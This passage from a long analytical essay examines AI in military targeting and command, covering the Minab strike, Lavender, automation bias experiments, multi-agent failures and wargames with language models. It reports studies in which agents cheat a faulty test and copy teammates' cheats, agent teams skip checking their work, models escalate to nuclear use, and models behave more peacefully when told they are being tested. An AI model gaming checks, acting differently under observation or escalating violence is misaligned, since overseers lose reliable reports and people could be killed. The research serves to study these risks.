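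Press reports give three explanations for the strike, and each rests on different evidence.

Bad data is the best supported of the three, because the satellite pictures confirm what the anonymous officials told The New York Times. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an analyst wrote a note about the school in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. Analysts then reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. Iran's navy had also been a lower priority for the DIA than its missiles, which may be why nobody had corrected the record.

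Senior commanders approved strikes on some Iranian targets despite warnings in the databases that the intelligence on them was badly out of date, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review of a U.S. strike, who listed over-reliance on Palantir's AI among a series of preventable failures. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the investigation. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. In March, however, officials had told The New York Times that the error looked like a common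 human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

The March and September accounts can be reconciled. Maven may have worked as designed and put a wrong entry on a list, and officers may have assumed that anything on the list had already been checked. That would be both human error and over-reliance. The September officials also had six more months of evidence. But no one outside the government can read the review they described, and a commander under investigation has a reason to blame a computer.

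| Failure | Who reported it | What might have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Officials briefed on the first inquiry; satellite pictures | A correct entry in the target database |
| Ignored warnings | CNN's anonymous sources | Checking every entry with a warning before approving it |
| Over-reliance on software | Officials who described the review to Bloomberg | An officer who looked at a recent picture of the building |

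The same kind of mistake happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies what staffs already do.

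Adding more people to the approval chain doesn't help much if they all read the same entry, because they will tend to make the same mistake. At Minab, an analyst with a recent satellite image would have been an independent check, and more useful than several additional approvals.

Software could supply some of that independence. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, with mismatches flagged for a person to examine. The Pentagon had lost some of the people whose job was to look for such mismatches. ProPublica reports that the department dissolved a programme for reducing civilian harm the year before the war and forced out one of its senior advisers.

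### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). That could be narrowly true even if the review is right, because officers can rely too much on software that has no bugs. But a system that shows old and new entries the same way makes over-reliance more likely, and its designers bear some responsibility for that.

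Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software in the strike, according to Amnesty International USA. He also said that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported in June. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a person made the final decision at Minab. Both men are probably right, but we can infer little from that about how closely anyone examined the target.

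The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the strike, though the first two stages of its standard damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. CNN's sources say nobody ordered the third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. An American official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it. The investigating officer submitted a first report to CENTCOM in April. In July two dozen Democratic senators complained that they still had not seen it, and Trump said he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". The findings were still secret as of 26 November.

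The missing report also makes it hard to say what human approval caught in the rest of the campaign. CENTCOM counts the targets it struck, but it has not said how many proposals officers rejected or how many of those rejections were right. It is therefore unclear how many strikes like the one on Minab they stopped, if any.

The United States has rarely admitted harm from AI-assisted strikes. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, describes an earlier case in which computer vision had helped American forces find targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a car hit by the strike. To save him, someone would have had to notice him in the street just before impact, not just check whether the car was a valid target.

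### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The most quoted figure about human approval comes from Gaza. In Small Wars Journal, Lacey repeats a claim that Lavender, an Israeli system, produced targets so fast that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each one. This differs slightly, but importantly, from the original report.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army's Lavender software used data about Gaza's residents to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. According to Abraham, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it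 was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

In Abraham's account, an officer spent 20 seconds because he chose to or because his superiors expected it. Abraham gives no indication that taking longer would have let the targets escape, and many of them were at home when the bombs fell.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts overlap, since a database that cross-references people can also produce a list of suspects. They conflict over how carefully anyone examined the names, and the army gave no review times to compare with the officer's. His figure comes from one anonymous person describing his own work, so it is good evidence that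 some approvals were very quick but weak evidence about the average.

If the 90 percent figure was right, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would have been wrong. Checking that the target is a man catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman. It would miss a male civil defence worker or a man with a militant's old phone. An officer who checked nothing else would have overruled hardly any of Lavender's selections, so he could barely have improved its accuracy.

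More thorough checks would not have needed an enormous staff. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, and 55 officers working eight hours a day could finish in six weeks.

### The staff needed for half an hour per target

The same calculation for Iran gives an even shorter interval, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is one every 4.2 minutes. But officers can work in parallel, so each target can get more time than that. Half an hour for each target comes to 6,500 hours, or about 171 hours a day, which is the work of about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts.

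The sum leaves out days off, handovers and fatigue. It also counts only the targets that American forces struck, although reviewers also spend time on the ones they reject. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* quotes the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, who estimated that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. The official average was about 340 targets a day, so either he was describing the busiest days or officers rejected more proposals than he thought.

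Checking a target can also take more than one kind of expertise. An analyst who can tell a barracks from a school in a satellite picture may not read Persian, and estimating the blast radius and giving legal advice may take two more people. If all four specialists need half an hour each, one target takes two hours of staff time instead of half an hour.

| Assumption, at half an hour per review | Officers needed each day |
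|---|---|
| One officer reviews each target struck | 21 |
| The same, plus one rejected proposal for every target struck | 43 |
| One officer reviews each of 1,000 proposals a day | 63 |
| Four specialists review each target struck | 86 |

A military that can send two aircraft carriers to a war can probably find even 86 people to check its targets, although training them takes years and some would have to leave other work. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands.

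Peaks in the number of proposed targets are harder to handle. Reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets once would have taken 63 officers, and far more if the proposals had all arrived within an hour. But planners had longer to prepare for the first day than for any other. Because a school stays in one place, an analyst could have spent half an hour on the building in Minab at any time in the previous ten years. If commanders added it to the list in a last-minute rush, they could have left it for the second day, when American forces struck only about 250 targets.

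The 4,000 dynamic targets are different because some could leave. A missile launcher may drive away ten minutes after a drone finds it, so requiring half an hour of review would often mean letting it go. On average only about four such targets appeared each hour, which would keep two officers busy. An hour with ten would need five officers, and no review would finish in time if the launchers left after ten minutes. For such targets, an army has to accept a shorter check, decide in advance where it may strike without a longer one, or lose some of them.

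This limits how far the war supports Lacey. Speed can explain a hurried decision about a launcher but not one about a fixed building, and about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not dynamic. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. For most targets, that window depended on how many reviewers the military assigned and how fast it chose to strike. The hurry may not have achieved much. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

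### Experiments on automation bias

Half an hour of review helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for errors, and automation bias could lead her to look for reasons to agree with the software instead. Researchers have measured this effect for decades, usually by giving people a machine that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

In one of the best-known tests, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students fly a simple simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which the students knew to be fully reliable. Half of them also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students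 followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

Like the students who missed events, officers may never hear about the 2019 note because the software left it out and they stopped looking for themselves. An officer who approves a target while a picture of a playground is available on another screen is more like the students who followed bad advice. Approval procedures mostly guard against bad advice and do little about omissions, since the person approving a target is judging what the software has proposed.

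*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments closer to a real strike, in which 558 people operated a simulated armed drone. They saw a series of images marked to show which were hostile, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The images went by so fast, however, that participants had good reason to doubt their memory.

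Military officers have more training than students, and training helps people reject bad suggestions from software, but even experts often accept them. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that the researchers said came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right only 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced 45 percent.

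In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's trust in its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, each described as more or less reliable, and they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser also affected how often they changed their answers.

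If officers behave the same way, a short course on AI could do harm by moving them from mild distrust to too much trust. But the participants were members of the public, with no career at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. Pressure from above could make officers more compliant than the participants, while fear of killing civilians could make them more careful.

Automation bias is also an imperfect explanation for Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the databases produced warnings as well as targets, and the commanders accepted the targets but bypassed the warnings. People who simply trusted computers would have heeded both. A simpler explanation is that the commanders wanted a long list of targets quickly and trusted whatever helped them get one. Better training in AI would do little about that. A rule that blocked approval of any target with an unresolved warning might do more,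 provided that commanders in a hurry couldn't switch it off.

Armies could also measure how well their reviewers catch bad proposals. Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could similarly slip false proposals into its queue, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, and remove them before anyone fired. Commanders would have some reason to rely on reviewers' approval if they caught 18 out of 20, but if they caught only two, it would be close to worthless, however long each review took.

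## Would AI agents follow a commander's intent, and would they escalate?

In Lacey's war nobody reviews targets, because people stop making decisions once the fighting starts. The outcome then depends on what AI agents do with the orders people wrote beforehand. An agent could follow an order exactly and still ruin the plan, or understand a rule and break it. Even if the agents on both sides followed their orders, they might escalate a small clash.

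### Two orders for one swarm

In Lacey's Small Wars Journal article, a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 in a failed attack on the first of its ten targets. The article doesn't give the wording of the intent that would guide the surviving drones, although that wording determines where they go. Suppose the planners allowed 1,000 drones for each target, and after the failed attack the agent in charge raises its estimates of how many the best-defended targets will require.

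| Target | What it is | Drones now needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missile battery on the northern air route | 4,000 |
| 2 | Radar on the northern air route | 2,000 |
| 3 | Missile battery on the southern air route, beside a hospital | 3,000 |
| 4 to 10 | Seven supply depots, away from both routes | 1,000 each |

An agent ordered to *destroy the most targets* would start with the easiest. It would send 7,000 drones to the depots and the last 2,000 to the radar. That would destroy eight of the ten targets, but a missile battery would still cover each route, so the aircraft waiting behind the drones couldn't get through.

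An agent ordered to *open a corridor at least cost* would send 3,000 drones to the battery beside the hospital and leave the other nine targets alone. If its orders counted civilian deaths as a cost, it might instead send 6,000 drones north to destroy Targets 1 and 2. In all three cases the agent would have followed its orders.

The planners could easily miss this problem. If 1,000 drones had been enough for each target, the swarm could have destroyed all ten, and the two orders would have seemed interchangeable. The difference appears only when there are too few drones to destroy every target, so simulations in which the plan worked would not reveal it.

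### Why tens of thousands of pages would leave gaps

The planners could add that the corridor matters more than the depots, and forbid attacks near hospitals. But the enemy might then evacuate a hospital or move a battery next to a school, or the air force might cancel the flights that needed the corridor. If only 20 such yes-or-no facts mattered, they could combine in about a million ways, and a 50,000-page order would have to cover about 21 combinations per page. With 30 such facts, it would have to cover more than 21,000 per page.

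Nobody would write an order like that. Planners would use general rules, such as accepting harm to civilians only when the military gain is clearly greater. A rule like this covers a vast number of cases, but it leaves the agent to make the judgement people had meant to make in advance. Rules can also conflict. An order with 1,000 rules has almost 500,000 pairs, and the planners would have to decide which rule takes priority in each pair that could conflict.

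Lacey points out that older war plans could leave out most moral limits because people trusted human commanders to make the right decisions about killing. An AGI, which by his definition understands orders as well as any officer, would probably work out what the planners meant. But it would also have to act on that understanding, and experiments show that current agents don't always do so.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

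In a large force, each agent could do its own job well while nobody checked whether the corridor was open. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure by giving the same work to single agents and to teams.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the other 73 at $500 each, the average comes to $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money, much as a command agent might have to weigh civilian lives against drones.

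In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models, usually about 30 times in each arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

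The transcripts suggest that the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Together these behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because other people are there too. The pattern was less clear in a second task, a program that recommended news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. So a more capable model may make this problem worse in one task and better in another.

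Several obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, did not reliably help. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with a lead agent that had authority to change any part of the program. The specification alone brought only modest, uneven gains, apparently because it made agents more cautious in their own part of the work but did not make them check the whole.

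This is a problem for Lacey's plan, because a commander's intent is also a document. An army might do better to make one agent responsible for opening the corridor and let it take drones from the others. But that agent would need to stay in contact with the rest of the swarm, and the enemy would have a strong reason to jam or hack it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also break an unambiguous rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the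 faulty test.

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a record of a teammate's cheat passing, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after the cheating first spread, 30 percent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 percent copied one marked as accepted in the record.

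The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But models may rank differently in other settings. Hu and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaid, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

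A swarm could easily have a faulty test of its own. Suppose its software counts a radar as destroyed once the radar stops transmitting. Radar crews may switch off when they think they are under attack, so an agent could fly a few drones past, wait for the radar to go silent and record a success. Other agents would see that the software had accepted this shortcut and might copy it. The corridor would look open until the aircraft arrived and the crews switched their radars back on.

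### How far office work resembles war

Lacey's war would have all the features that caused trouble in these experiments. His agents would have goals they couldn't all fully meet, narrow jobs within a larger operation, shared records of what had worked, and automatic measures of success. The enemy would also try to cause these failures. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an enemy who hacked one command agent could do the same.

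The percentages probably wouldn't be the same for military agents. Every problem in Vaid's study was a programming task with one faulty test, and Srinivasan and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used only Anthropic's models. An army would train its agents for years on recorded exercises, and could choose a model that rarely cheats. But it would also find cheating much harder to detect than a researcher would, since a researcher can read the code an agent has written, while a military staff might not know for hours whether the drones had really destroyed a radar.

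### Crisis games with language models

An agent that understands its orders might still choose more force than its commander wanted. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which eight copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. None of the five models tested de-escalated significantly, and all of them built up their armed forces. Some games had sudden, hard-to-predict jumps in violence.

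GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the games that began in peace, which amounts to more than one strike per game because a game contained hundreds of actions. A version of GPT-4 without training in safety or in following instructions chose nuclear strikes about 7 percent of the time.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game. The 107 experts, in 21 teams, faced a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams facing the same choices. The models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. In the first of the game's two moves, GPT-3.5 chose more often than the experts to let a new AI weapon fire by itself, and GPT-4 chose more often to let it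 select targets. Lamparth and colleagues judged both models more likely than the experts to escalate at this stage, although both also strongly favored holding fire unless fired upon.

Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the models' simulated teams did. A commander might therefore struggle to make such a model cautious by describing a cautious officer for it to imitate.

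The best-known recent games are much more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose from about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

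Deadlines seemed to make a great difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. But military orders often set deadlines, and the agents in an opening battle would have very little time.

Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, criticise how people have read these results. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. They find the escalation unsurprising, because the models learned from a literature on nuclear strategy that contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. States also exaggerate in public how willing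 they are to use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict what a president would do, but it is less of an objection here, since Lacey's agents would make the decisions themselves and might have learned from the same books.

### What changed the results

Two studies from August 2026 show that models' answers depend heavily on the question they are asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. The threat rates may matter more in practice, because most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of the decision to launch, but a model could still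 advise those people to make threats.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision. Each advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor morality. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 launched every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

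The four sets of figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the studies by their percentages.

| Study | What the percentage measures | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Share of all actions in games that began in peace, for models with safety training | 0 to 0.21 percent |
| Payne | Share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons | 95 percent |
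| Jensen and colleagues | Share of answers to crisis questions | Under 2 percent |
| Touchent | Share of decisions by a country already winning, with instructions in English | 0 to 100 percent |

GPT-5.2 took part in the last three studies. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, used tactical ones in some of Payne's games and always launched in Touchent's. Calling the model restrained or aggressive therefore makes little sense without describing its orders and the situation. The instructions in Touchent's study resemble a commander's intent that omits the moral limits, and most of the models did not apply such limits on their own.

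Smaller changes also affected the results. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English but left the rest of the instructions in English, the model's launch rate fell from 93 to 37 percent. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual policies.

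Models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model's five answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Officers could therefore approve a plan because it went well in a simulation, then see the same agents act differently in the war under the same orders. They would need to run each simulation many times and look at the worst results as well as the average.

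### Do the models know that it is a game?

A model might escalate in these games only because it recognises that nobody can get hurt. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined a related possibility, that models answer differently when told they are being tested. The study asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations, then repeated the questions with one added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to go to war.

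The extra sentence also changed what influenced the models' answers most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was added, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success; they did not clearly give more to civilian deaths. If models behave better when they recognise a safety test, such tests will make them look more peaceful than they are.

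Recognising a game may have the opposite effect, because a model that would refuse to recommend a real attack may treat a launch in a game much like taking a piece in chess. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. This effect probably inflates the figures in that study, and perhaps in Payne's. It is less likely to explain the escalation that Rivera and colleagues found, because they told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, though the models could have guessed they were in one.

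Researchers can sometimes see in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models that control robots, partly through hazardous tasks. The models showed signs of suspecting a test in 19 percent of tasks that needed a single answer, but in only 6 percent of those in which they controlled a robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of cases when it suspected a test and in 39 percent when it didn't. In one case, a model that suspected a test reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

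Military tests are especially easy for a model to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a very high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test, because nobody yet uses models for such work. Nobody has fought a war with millions of drones, so any rehearsal of one would look like a rehearsal. An agent that had fought thousands of simulated wars might also mistake the real one for another simulation. Armies could at least run the same scenario with different descriptions of its purpose, as Chupilkin recommends for safety tests, and distrust any agent whose behaviour changed much.

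### How one error could start a war

Two automatic forces could escalate a conflict even if neither had an aggressive agent. Trading programs drove down share prices in a similar way on 6 May 2010, after a large American investor used a program to sell futures contracts tied to those prices. Regulators found that the program set its pace at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices plunged within minutes. The fall in the futures market stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and most prices soon recovered.

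The selling program had followed instructions that suited a normal day. Suppose two drone forces face each other across a strait, and a faulty drone fires one missile at the other side. The other side's software detects an attack but can't tell it was a mistake. It is programmed to deter further attacks by firing back with one and a half times the force it estimates the enemy used. The first side's software follows the same rule. If each reply takes ten seconds, a single reply reaches about 1,000 missiles in just under three minutes, before most officers could find out what had started the exchange.

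Whether such a clash grows depends on both sides' rules. If one side replies with *a* times the force it receives and the other with *b* times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The clash grows if that product is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. If both sides reply with 1.5 times the force, the product is 2.25. If one side replied with only 0.6 times the force, the product would be 0.9, and the fighting would fade even if the other side kept its rule. One side could therefore stop an accident from spreading if it were cautious enough to offset the other's rule.

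Payne's games included accidents of this kind. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the change only to that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Models did not always try to explain to their opponents that an escalation was accidental. Claude once reasoned that an accident its opponent didn't know about could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

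Armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt trading for everyone at once, and a ceasefire cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way a recovery can undo a fall in share prices. But each army could build a pause into its own forces. For example, its software might automatically fire up to 100 missiles in reply, then only defend its forces until a person decided what to do. In the clash across the strait, the replies would pass that limit after two minutes.

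Lacey would object that a real attacker would use the pause to win. But the limit could depend on the size of the attack. His scenario opens with thousands of swarms, which look nothing like a single missile, so an army could allow a large automatic reply to a large attack and still require a person to approve any escalation of a small one. This would not help if faulty sensors led the software to report a thousand launches that had never happened. To catch that mistake, someone would need a separate source of information, such as a second set of sensors or a telephone line to the other side, and enough time to use it.

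## Would intelligence overcome numbers, deception and supply?

Even if AI agents followed their orders, avoided accidental escalation and planned better than any human staff, they would still need enough weapons, some idea of where the enemy was, and a way to replace their losses. Better thinking would help with all three, but it couldn't make up for a shortage of ten thousand drones or for reconnaissance photographs that were never taken.

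RAND's January 2026 report on future warfare divides war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mass and deception are both ways to beat an opponent who may think as well as you do.

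### Why numbers count twice

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of aircraft on the two sides. Each *A* aircraft destroys *a* enemy aircraft an hour, and each *B* aircraft destroys *b*. The two sides then lose aircraft at these rates:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves d*A*/d*B* = *bB*/*aA*, or *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

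*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger fleet fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more aircraft. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that if the two strengths are exactly equal, both fleets shrink towards zero and neither wins.

ScienceBlog describes a RAND example in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper ones. Each of the 300 is nine times as effective as an opponent, so their combined strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper side's strength is 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference.

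In the calculation, each of the 300 better fighters kills nine times as fast as an opponent does. Over the whole battle, the cheaper side loses 646 aircraft and destroys all 300, or about two for one. ScienceBlog describes the advantage as nine aircraft killed for every one lost, but at that ratio the 300 fighters would destroy 2,700 aircraft before they ran out.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have offset it, since three is the square root of nine. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the best anyone can achieve against a sophisticated enemy. A comparison of two aircraft is weak evidence for that limit, and AGI might well exceed it.

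But the square root limits the value of a bigger advantage. Lacey thinks an AGI might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the first day. Under the square law, an enemy whose AI hadn't improved at all could cancel that with about 3.2 times as many weapons, because 3.2 is roughly the square root of ten.

### When the square law fails

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the first minute, that none runs out of ammunition, and that neither side sends reinforcements. The result for RAND's two fleets can reverse if they meet differently, even if the fleets themselves stay the same.

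| How the fleets meet | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All 950 cheaper fighters attack together | Cheaper side | 304 |
| The 950 attack in two equal waves | Superior side | 200 |
| The aircraft fight separate one-on-one duels | Superior side | 194 |

Separate duels follow a linear law, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the number of fighters. According to *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), the linear law also applies to weapons such as artillery that fire at an area instead of a chosen target.

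Getting 950 aircraft from many bases to one place at the same moment takes planning, and so does catching them before they join up. A better planner could therefore win this battle from either side, but only because the two sides are close in strength. If there were 2,000 of the cheaper fighters, the first wave of 1,000 would be enough to defeat the superior side.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains that Lanchester had in mind a steady stream of bullets and shells, whereas missiles and drones arrive in salvos. The naval researcher Wayne Hughes wrote separate equations for salvos and found that a weaker fleet could destroy a stronger one by firing first. Suppose each of the 300 superior fighters carries four long-range missiles and half of them hit. They would destroy 600 opponents before anyone fired back, then face the other 350 with no missiles left. With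 six missiles each and a 60 percent hit rate, they could destroy all 950. In such a battle, the number of missiles matters at least as much as the skill of the pilot, human or AI.

Lanchester's equations also have a mixed record against real battles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that researchers have applied them to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, sometimes with unsatisfactory results. RAND's example illustrates well why numbers matter, but it is not a reliable way to forecast an air war.

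### Precise mass

Numbers would matter less if better weapons cost only slightly more than worse ones. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The winning fleet of 950 robotic fighters in RAND's example would therefore cost as much as 202 J-20s, about a third less than 300 would. Under the square law, a J-20 would have to be more than 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter to be worth its price, compared with only 4.7 times if the aircraft fought separate duels.

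Nobody has measured how a Valkyrie would do against a J-20, and RAND's nine-to-one ratio comes from two other aircraft. The saving is easier to believe, because a robotic fighter needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it to keep a pilot in practice. The software has to be good enough to fly the aircraft, but it can be much less capable than AGI.

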